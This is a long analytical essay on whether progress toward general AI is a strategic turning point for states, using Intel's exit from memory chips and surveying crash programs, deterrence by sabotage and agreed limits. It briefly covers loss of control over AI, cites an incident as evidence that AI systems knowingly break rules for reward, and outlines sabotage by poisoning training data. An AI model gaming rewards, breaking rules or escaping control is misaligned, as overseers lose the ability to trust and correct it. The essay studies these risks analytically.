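# Is Progress Toward General AI a Strategic Turning Point for States?

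## What a strategic inflection point is, and what it would mean for AI to be one

A strategic inflection point is a change in basic conditions so large that a strategy which worked before it fails after it. The phrase comes from business, where Andrew Grove, then chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, made it famous in his 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive*. Strategists now debate whether progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, will alter the balance of power so much that existing national strategies stop working. The debate concerns the United States and China above all. The race between them is likely to intensify as AGI comes nearer, according to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by experts in AI and international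 relations.

### Intel and the memory chip

Intel started in 1968 making memory chips, and for a few years it had practically the whole market. In the early 1980s Japanese producers began to beat it on quality and price. *Intel's Near Death Moment*, a Commoncog case study that quotes Grove's book at length, describes a memo in which one Japanese firm told its sales staff to undercut Intel's quotes by 10%, and by another 10% if Intel responded with a new quote. Intel's market share fell to 2 or 3%, yet many of its top managers still thought of it as a memory company, according to Stanford GSB (1996), where Grove taught. Profits fell from $198 million in 1984 to less than $2 million in 1985, according to Tedlow (2005), *The education of Andy Grove*.

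In mid-1985 Grove asked Gordon Moore, who then ran the company, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that he would get Intel out of memory chips. They did it themselves and staked the company on the microprocessor, which Intel had long treated as a sideline. Intel fired some 8,000 people and lost more than $180 million in 1986, but then had ten very good years.

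Grove later decided that the word "point" was misleading because the transition took three years. He also noticed that by the time he and Moore made up their minds, only one of Intel's eight chip plants was still making memory chips. Production planners had gradually moved capacity to microprocessors because microprocessors earned more. The company had made much of the shift before its leaders knew it was necessary, so the final decision cost less.

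### Telling a turning point from noise

Grove said in a 1998 address, *Keynote Transcript*, that a fundamental change of strategy is "almost a definition" of an inflection point. This is a bit circular. An event identified by the response it forces is easy to recognize afterwards but hard to recognize at the time. Grove admitted that he had never found a satisfactory way to tell a monumental change from an ordinary one. He offered warning signs, such as a sudden change in which competitor a company fears most. He thought data would not settle the matter, because a company's figures describe its past and an inflection point starts small. In *Fear and Go Far, Intel's Chief Executive Advises*, he told the Los Angeles Times that the problem was like forecasting the size of a storm without knowing all the factors that feed it.

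When Grove applied his own checklist to the Internet in 1996, the result was that the Internet was not an inflection point for Intel, but he told Weber (1996), in *How 'Paranoia' Has Helped Intel Rise to the Top*, "I don't believe my own analysis."

A company can also see a turning point where there is none. In the early 1990s, after nearly missing a real turning point in the memory business, Intel nearly reorganized itself around RISC, a newer chip design that engineers across the industry admired. Two subordinates talked Grove out of abandoning the company's established design. "We almost wrecked the company," he told Tedlow.

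Grove advised companies to experiment first and commit later, because a definitive decision made too early is likely to be wrong. Weber objected that this sounded like hedging, which Grove's book warns against. Grove replied that early experiments are part of reaching the decision, though they do have to end. Robert Burgelman, the Stanford professor who taught with Grove, described one trap in which nobody debates and another in which everybody keeps arguing and nobody acts. Grove also held that once a company commits, it must make room for each new activity by dropping an old one that would make sense only if the old conditions continued.

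### From companies to countries

Burgelman and Grove, in *Strategic Dissonance*, traced inflection points to changes in an industry's basic dynamics, winning strategies and dominant technologies. A state's strategy rests on comparable assumptions about which rivals can threaten it, what its allies are worth and what its armed forces can deter. At a strategic inflection point, enough of these assumptions would fail that the old strategy would no longer work.

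People often say that AI is important or improving fast, but both claims are weaker than saying it is a strategic inflection point. A technology can be used in every hospital, bank and barracks without changing a country's strategic assumptions. Fast improvement need not change the balance of power either, because that depends on states' relative strength. If AI doubles the output of two rival states over ten years, both are far richer but neither has gained on the other. Zweibelson (2026) makes the full claim in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, which expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and to bring an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought and the future of war.

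The comparison with Intel is limited because a state cannot leave its rivalries the way Intel could leave a market. A state's rivals may also react to the change of strategy itself, sometimes dangerously, which makes choosing a response harder than it was for Grove.

That choice is between a pivot and a hedge. A pivot is a large, costly and hard-to-reverse reordering of national strategy around one expected future. A hedge is limited spending and preparation that keeps a state tolerably safe in several futures and leaves later choices open. Suppose a family's house stands by a river that may be starting to flood more often. Buying insurance and moving the valuables upstairs would be a hedge, while selling the house and moving to another town would be a pivot. The family might also agree to leave once the river gauge passes a certain mark. An observable event like this, chosen in advance,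 is a trigger.

In an interview with RAND, the policy institute where he directs research on global risks, Jim Mitre discussed two possible pivots. One is a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, which might spur China to race. The other is a moratorium until developers are certain they can control the technology, which might let China pull ahead. Mitre objects that both over-optimize for a single problem.

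### What counts as AGI

Strategists mostly use AGI for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks. (Since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, which is a different use.)

Authors define AGI differently because they are measuring different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists several definitions. Under one, a system qualifies if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter one requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another compares the system with a well-educated adult across ten mental domains, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57% on it. Musser adds in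 *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

More evidence about what a system can do will not necessarily end such disputes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early model, critics largely agreed with them about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted. Company leaders have used the term even more loosely. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had already been achieved, using the modest test of an AI agent that builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. In September 2026 he said again that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's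 president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition.

At the end of 2026, AI is very strong but still uneven. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that prompted those remarks, scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical command-line work. In September 2026, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when AGI Society described it that month.

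A government can plan for advanced AI without settling what counts as general AI. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "potentially unknowable" and argue that increasingly advanced AI will reshape economies and militaries whether or not anyone has crossed it. For example, a defence ministry needs to know whether a rival's AI can break into its command networks, and that does not depend on whether the AI qualifies as general.

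### Four conditions for a turning point

The strongest form of the turning-point claim is that AI could give one state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might give its first owner such an advantage through the sudden emergence of a "decisive wonder weapon". He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% in the field. For AI to change the balance of power this much, four things would all have to be true.

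For AI to be a strategic inflection point, its progress would have to break from trend. While AI improves along a steady path, even a steep one, rivals can see roughly what is coming and adjust. The usual candidate for a break is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman pose three questions that any AI strategy should address, the first of which is whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or enter a long plateau. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, thinks that superintelligence would transform the whole strategic landscape but is "not a given".

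The leader would then have to stay ahead. Intel once had nearly all of the memory market and lost it to firms that learned to make the same thing better. In AI, fast-following means catching up by copying a leader's advances, stealing them, repeating them independently or distilling them (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Experts disagree sharply about how far fast-following can go. Brandt and Segal surveyed foreign policy experts between April and June 2026 for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Of those who answered, 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) in 2035, and 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. Hardly anyone chose the middle of the scale. The 46% were not necessarily predicting a lasting lead, since the two or three actors could include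 the United States and China, with neither ahead.

Capability must also turn into wealth and military force, which requires diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the moment a system can do something, its deployment, and the transformation of society. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests how wide those gaps might be. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires economic deployment. The exact dates are not very reliable, because question wording alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, but that is too little to explain a 69-year gap.

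Finally, a state with second-strike capability can answer a nuclear first strike with unacceptable damage, so even a richer, more capable rival has to fear retaliation. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to undo this deterrent, perhaps by finding hidden submarines, stopping missiles in flight or disabling the systems that transmit launch orders. A state with its deterrent intact could still lose markets, allies or a local war, which would be serious but well short of having to submit to a rival's will.

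Because all four must hold, the claim is more demanding than any one of them. If, for illustration, each has a 60% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. But they may not be independent. AI that improves itself might also widen the leader's margin, speed up its industry and find new ways to counter nuclear forces. If a break from trend raised the chance of each of the other three to 90%, the chance of all four would be 0.6 × 0.9³, or about 44%. So two people who agree on how likely a break from trend is can still reach very different estimates for the whole claim if they disagree about how much it would raise the chances of the other three.

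Someone can therefore consistently expect AI to transform economies and deny the geopolitical claim. A transformative technology greatly changes life and work, but it is strategically decisive only if it changes what one state can make another do. For example, someone might expect AI to remake medicine, law and manufacturing within twenty years, but also expect every large country to have much the same AI within months of the leader. On that view, the second condition fails, and the balance of power stays roughly the same however large the economic change.

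### Acting before the evidence is in

A state may have to act before anyone can show that the four conditions hold, because power plants, chip factories and hardened military networks take years to build. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, writing around the start of 2026, put AGI one to four years away. A government that thinks a turning point is unlikely may therefore still prepare early, if preparing late would be ruinous. A government that thinks one is likely may still hold back from a pivot, for fear of provoking the race it hopes to win. Intel's history supports both choices, since the company waited too long to leave the memory chip business but was right to hold off on switching to RISC processors.

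Strategists have sorted the resulting camps in several ways. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025), for example, uses the three groups in its title and counts Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among the skeptics. The disagreement comes down to three positions. The first is that progress toward AGI is a strategic turning point, close and probable enough that states should reorganize their strategy around it now. The second is that it is not a turning point, because at least one of the four conditions fails, and that states should treat AI as a major technology that existing strategy can absorb. The third is that nobody can yet know, and that states should hedge while they watch for evidence that would justify a pivot.

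## The case that it is a turning point, and the pivots that follow

People who see progress toward AGI as a strategic turning point mostly argue that AI will take over improving AI, progress will compound, and a small lead will grow into a large one. The leader would then gain military and economic means that its rivals cannot counter. They agree much less about what to do. Some want their own country to reach AGI first, others want states to threaten to sabotage any rival that tries, and others want limits that every major power accepts.

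### How a small lead could become a large one

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) made the best-known early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published shortly after OpenAI dismissed him. He measures progress in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra computing power. Dubach (2026) lays out the arithmetic in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, where bigger training runs and better algorithms each roughly triple effective compute every year.

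Progress breaks from its trend when AI systems do the research. In the essay's chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. At half an order of magnitude per year, a decade of progress is five orders of magnitude, or a 100,000-fold gain. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to going from a preschooler to a smart high schooler. He considers several bottlenecks, including scarce computing power for experiments and ideas that get harder to find, and thinks none would definitively slow progress.

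The faster algorithms improve, the larger the gap a head start creates. Suppose two countries are six months apart in algorithms alone. At the ordinary pace, the leader's algorithms are 10^0.25, or about 1.8 times, as good as the follower's. At five factors of ten a year, they are 10^2.5, or about 316 times, as good. But the follower is still only six months behind, and once it automates its own research, it can improve just as fast. The lead is therefore decisive only if the leader uses those six months to do something the follower cannot undo.

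Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer a more cautious version in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, equivalent to a million human researchers. Yet they assume development would speed up only tenfold, which leaves a lot of room for bottlenecks and still fits ten years of development into one. They add that even a process that never becomes explosive could keep the leader ahead for years.

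AI might become far more capable without waiting for new chip factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how this could happen on existing hardware, through better training methods and model designs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would speed up other fields too, driving a century of technological progress in a decade.

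### From better AI to power over rivals

The economic argument is that AI agents that can do skilled work turn capital into labor. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a country's power to depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year once robots automate physical work too.

Aschenbrenner's military argument, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had ample time to prepare its defenses, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. The American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to speed up military research so much that a lead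 of one to three years would be as decisive. If the intelligence explosion is very fast, a lead of months might be enough.

Two differences weaken the analogy. The coalition won with weapons it had already built and its troops knew how to use, whereas a superintelligence would at first produce mostly designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies to the first point that hacking needs no factories, so the first superintelligent systems might shut down a less advanced military before anyone deployed them widely. On nuclear weapons, he thinks better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. The strongest form of the turning-point claim depends on these conjectures about future engineering.

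Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most disputes, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear missiles. Only a "strategic monopoly", which would remove that threat too, is a decisive advantage in the full sense. But a government that saw a rival gain subnuclear dominance would probably not want to wait to see whether the rival went on to gain a strategic monopoly.

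### How the 2024 forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner put dates on many of his claims, so others could check them. The Free Press recalled in April 2026 that he expected machines to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and to be smarter than his readers by the end of the decade. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a March review in which Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis, found investment and algorithmic efficiency ahead of his forecasts and test scores broadly in line with them. Dubach, who looked at evidence up to May, credits him with foreseeing models that use far more computing power to think before they answer. OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024, about three months after his essay appeared. Aschenbrenner also saw early that electricity would hold back American data centers more than chips would. The deadline for his central forecast, AGI by 2027, has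 not yet passed, and people will probably disagree about whether the forecast came true.

His political forecasts were much less accurate. He expected Washington to absorb the leading labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028, with trillions of dollars from Congress and the backing of a coalition of democracies. By May 2026 none of this had happened, though some of his deadlines are still open. He also expected tighter export controls, but the United States loosened them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in return for a 25% levy.

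*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) identifies one clear technical miss, Aschenbrenner's forecast that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. Its author, commenting on the March check, put the best Chinese open models three to six months behind the frontier. This miss matters more than the others because Aschenbrenner's safety plan needs a lead of about two years. His successful forecasts support his trend lines for computing and capability, but they don't test whether a state that leads in AI can impose its will on the others.

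### Mythos and the five hard problems

In April 2026, people who worry about a sudden advantage from AI got a concrete example in Mythos, an Anthropic model that could reportedly find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws by itself in systems that banks, communications networks and water plants depend on. Anthropic restricted access to it. Frederick Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called Mythos the most consequential geopolitical warning of the moment, ahead of the war around Iran. He reported that central bankers and financial leaders in Washington that month brought it up in private as often as slow growth or debt. He sees Mythos as an early sign of a world in which the balance between attack and defense shifts in favor of whoever harnesses AI first.

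But Kempe also reported that a senior US official had told him OpenAI and Google were not far behind. If so, Mythos is better evidence that dangerous abilities can appear suddenly than that one developer can keep them to itself. Kempe uses "inflection point" to mean a choice between a race to win at any cost and new rules and institutions. He does not claim that the balance of power has already shifted.

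Mythos resembles the "wonder weapon" in Mitre's 2025 Senate testimony, an AI so good at exploiting flaws in enemy networks that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". The wonder weapon is the first of five hard national security problems that Mitre and Predd identified. The second is a slower shift in power as militaries adopt AGI, which could change whether hiding beats finding, precision beats mass, and central command beats local initiative. The third is a "malicious mentor" that walks amateurs through making dangerous weapons. The fourth is AI autonomous enough to count as an actor in world affairs, and the fifth is instability caused by the pursuit of AGI itself.

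Measures against one of these problems can worsen another. A government that rushes to get the wonder weapon first adds to the instability and leaves itself less time to make sure the AI stays under control. People who agree that AI could overturn the balance of power can therefore want opposite policies, depending on which problem worries them most. The policies are also hard to combine, because a crash program needs secrecy and well-protected data centers, deterrence by sabotage needs data centers that rivals can reach, and agreed limits need openness.

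### A crash program to arrive first

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the US government create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the proposal as an example of an American belief that the race has already begun. Zweibelson also wants the "Free World" to win, and calls on the military profession to develop a philosophy of war for that purpose.

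The original Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The AI version that Aschenbrenner describes would cost trillions of dollars and put the core researchers in a secure government facility. The largest computing cluster would need about 100 gigawatts of electricity, and he notes that China added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

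Security would have to come first, because in his view the labs guard their work so badly that China could steal the key algorithms or even a finished model. American spending would then have given China AGI too. Dubach doubts any amount of secrecy would be enough. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because a bomb needs rare uranium or plutonium, but a thief can copy a model's weights without limit.

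The main objection is that rivals would respond. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a compound in the American desert, easy to see from space and to attack, and staffed in large part by Chinese nationals because so many leading researchers are Chinese. Beijing would have reason to fear the project, because a superintelligence that the Americans lost control of would endanger everyone, and one they controlled would leave China at their mercy.

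Aschenbrenner accepts part of this. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, at least initially, but thinks the alternative is worse, because in a neck-and-neck race neither side could risk pausing. He argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could spend, say, six months making its systems safe. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept rules on safety and the spread of weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Rendall and colleagues cite alongside Aschenbrenner's.

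Rendall and colleagues think this plan rests on too many assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. Washington would then have to care about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly might also help a would-be dictator in the United States. China would get the offer only after losing the power to enforce it. Beijing can see this in advance, so it would do best to act before the offer arrives.

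Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in the collection from Perry World House and RAND. She thinks the dangerous time is the period before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer than a slow one. Her argument does not support a secret project, because secrecy would prolong the guessing. In the same collection, Miles Brundage objects that speed itself is the danger, because competitors under pressure cut corners on safety and security.

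### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the first state to reach superintelligence might dominate the rest, and conclude that no great power will let another reach it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project.

They describe a series of escalating methods. Spies might begin by reading a developer's internal messages. Insiders or hackers could then corrupt the training data or the model, so that an expensive training run produces a mediocre system. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and then missile strikes on data centers, though the three authors think the strikes would probably be unnecessary. A state in dire circumstances could also threaten targets unrelated to AI.

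In their view MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy and protection is hard. To build a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers could still get in. But they also think the balance needs upkeep:

- Rivals should agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972.
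- They should make the ladder clear to each other, so that nobody takes an act of sabotage for the start of a war.
- They should put large data centers far from cities.
- They should allow inspections that can tell a destabilizing project from an ordinary consumer service.

The standoff is meant to be temporary. Once economic growth had eased tensions, several powers would jointly supervise a slow, cautious move to superintelligence.

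Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats and extends a critique that he and two RAND colleagues published soon after the proposal appeared. He first doubts that the threat is credible. Each country's AI industry has hundreds of sites, and he argues that neither country could hit the other's without using nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers this by noting that a saboteur needs to stop only the project that threatens to pull far ahead. A cyberattack might do this, since training runs are unpredictable even without bugs and an attacker could hide among ordinary faults. But hiding the attack also weakens deterrence, because a government that mistakes it for bad luck will simply start the run again.

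Mazarr next objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but the path to superintelligence may consist of many small steps. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Inspections are meant to help with both problems, but inspectors need to know what they are looking for. An ordinary upgrade to a commercial model may look much like the start of an attempt to build superintelligence.

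Timing makes this worse, because the threat is hardest to believe early on, when it would work best. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. By then it might be too late, since, as Mazarr points out, a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it.

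His most serious objection is that MAIM would make war more likely. Nobody would know when the critical moment had come, so each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and either might attack on a false alarm. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual destruction kept the peace because each side could still retaliate after being hit, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides have to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that both situations involve mutual vulnerability, but under MAIM that vulnerability makes a first strike possible instead of discouraging it, as it did in the nuclear case.

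Mazarr would replace MAIM with Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs, monitor those programs closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make their societies and data centers harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience instead of an all-out race. Hardening data centers is the opposite of what MAIM advises. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Mueller notes that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

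Mazarr's alternative depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If it came suddenly, hardened data centers would protect the leader's project just when others had most to fear from it. His objections to MAIM about credibility, thresholds and intelligence do not depend on that expectation, and they apply even if the compounding-lead argument is right. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a policy for them to adopt.

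### Agreed limits

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues identified three risks in a race to superintelligence: a country may lose, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two. A race increases the third because safe AGI is harder and slower to build than unsafe AGI. Competitors have less time for safety research, put less money into it, share less of what they learn and face less public debate. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

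More competitors also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each of two states accepts an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With five states, it is about 41%. Hendrycks and colleagues share this worry. They recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and they fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more.

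An agreement to stop or slow down would need verification, and most critics object to it on that ground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that without inspections each side would suspect the other of cheating and continue development.

Aschenbrenner goes further, arguing that arms control is stable only when cheating gains little. The superpowers could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a few secret ones would have made no difference. If both had disarmed completely, a secret crash program could have given one side a decisive advantage. He thinks AI is like the second case, because a lead of months might be decisive. This is a problem for treaty advocates, because the argument that leads compound is both their reason for wanting a treaty and a reason to expect others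 to break it.

Rendall and colleagues concede that states might not accept the necessary monitoring, and they expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more faith in safety research, which a country can do alone and then share. No state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, and during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorized nuclear launches. They also propose bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, so they think restraint could still prevent a race.

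This would help with loss of control, but much less with the other two risks. It could even make a race more tempting, because a government that trusts its safety methods has one less reason to hold back.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, propose a narrower limit. They say AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look so alike that inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing commercial and military secrets. They would therefore make military uses easier to recognize rather than limit AI in general. A cartel of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinctive hardware or keep to separate networks, and would audit those systems. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same standards to get its military AI.

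They expect companies to join out of self-interest. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are also major buyers of AI and could offer members help with detection and enforcement that no company could provide for itself.

Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel would fail unless any secret lead is short, the gain from cheating is small, and the first state to reach AGI cannot eliminate its adversaries. These conditions amount to assuming that a small lead does not become a decisive one. The cartel therefore suits a world in which the leading powers stay roughly level, as they expect, but offers little to anyone who accepts the compounding-lead argument. Its rules would cover AI in weapons, so a commercial lab could still try to build superintelligence without breaking them.

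## The case that it is not a turning point, and the strategies that follow

The turning-point claim requires four conditions to hold together, so it fails if any one of them does. Skeptics dispute different conditions, though hardly any think AI is unimportant. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that better AI quickly becomes power, or that any country can stay ahead for long. Advocates of restraint in foreign policy think the United States is safe even if a rival gains on it. Other critics object to the idea of a race, or distrust the people who promote it.

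### Why AGI might not be a milestone

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor class AI as a "normal" technology like electricity and the internet, which also transformed economies. They argue mainly that a technology changes the world when people put it to use, which takes decades, and that people can shape its effects along the way.

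A month later they applied this to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They start with the atomic bomb because so many people think of AGI as a new Manhattan Project. The bomb made sense as a goal partly because nobody could doubt whether it worked, and partly because it immediately helped end a world war and reorder international politics. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no particular level of ability marks the arrival of AGI, and they expect a system that meets somebody's definition to have no immediate effect on the world. They see no reason for a government to act on a company's announcement that it has built AGI, and they point out that companies have strong commercial reasons to make one.

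The prediction about declarations is safe, since a declaration changes nothing by itself. But particular tasks may have a threshold even if general ability has none. An AI that almost gets into a rival's command network is of little use in a war, so a small improvement that lets it succeed could matter a lot.

They argue more broadly that capability is not power, because an AI can be very good at something and still lack the access, equipment or authority to act on it. Narayanan gave an example in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. The superintelligence that people expect to cure diseases could not remove that limit with any amount of computing in a lab.

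Changing organizations is the slowest part of adopting a new technology. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried to replace the steam engine with it but keep the gears and belts that carried power around the building, which did not work. It took 40 years to learn that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, and that owners could therefore lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers. Narayanan expects AI to follow a similar path, and thinks organizational change has hardly begun even in software.

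Software is a good test of the argument because programmers adopted AI agents early. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They attribute the gap to the parts of the job other than writing code, since someone still has to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it.

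Narayanan estimates that coding, the middle stage, is perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes coding eight times faster and changes nothing else, the whole job takes 2/3 + 1/24, or about 71%, as long, and output rises by about 41%. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only half. The observed 30% is in the right range, though lines of code are a crude measure of speed.

So a lot depends on whether the other two-thirds stay slow. One reason to expect them to is that AI is still unreliable. Narayanan's team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, which a business can work with, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which would make it mostly useless for automation.

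The other reason is that societies can choose to keep people accountable through liability law and regulation. That seems plausible within a country but less so between rivals, because a government that fears falling behind may remove the human check from its own armed forces, or assume that its rival already has.

### How broad adoption shifts power

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow part of their framework from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about how technological revolutions change which country is strongest. Ding thinks general-purpose technologies raise productivity a little in many industries, and only after decades, so the country that gains most is the one that spreads them most widely, even if it didn't invent them. In his view, this effect is missing from the usual account, in which a country rises by dominating the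 newest industries early and collecting the profits.

Ding's account of the late nineteenth century shows the difference. Between about 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. If early dominance of new industries had decided the outcome, Germany would have been the stronger candidate, since its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes and led much of industrial chemistry. Ding credits the American rise largely to machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to standard sizes. British engineers had pioneered many of these tools, but American gunmakers used them to make parts that fitted together with little hand filing, and the methods then spread to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars.

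Ding attributes this to what he calls skill infrastructure rather than to better American science. Land-grant colleges and technical schools trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, and professional societies agreed on standard screws and parts, so a method that worked in one factory was easy to copy in the next. Germany had excellent scientists, but in Ding's view it spread mechanical skills less widely.

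Ding's theory explains how the balance of power changes, so he can hardly deny that AI might change it, but he denies that the change comes from developing the technology first. A slow change can still be a strategic inflection point (Intel's took three years). If one country spread AI through its economy much better than its rivals did, the rivals' strategies could fail slowly, and a government that had spent everything on building the best model would be among the losers.

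The argument is weakest in its analogy to machine tools, which could not train machinists, whereas AI might help with its own adoption, for instance by teaching staff or connecting itself to old software. The figures on software releases suggest that this has not yet removed the bottlenecks, even for the people best placed to try it.

### A race without a finish line

Another group of critics objects to the word "race". In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of RAND draws on his colleagues' distinction between five races. Countries compete to develop AGI, to adopt AI across their economies, to dominate the global market for it, and to turn it into military and intelligence power. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they need to avoid. A country can lead in one race and trail in another.

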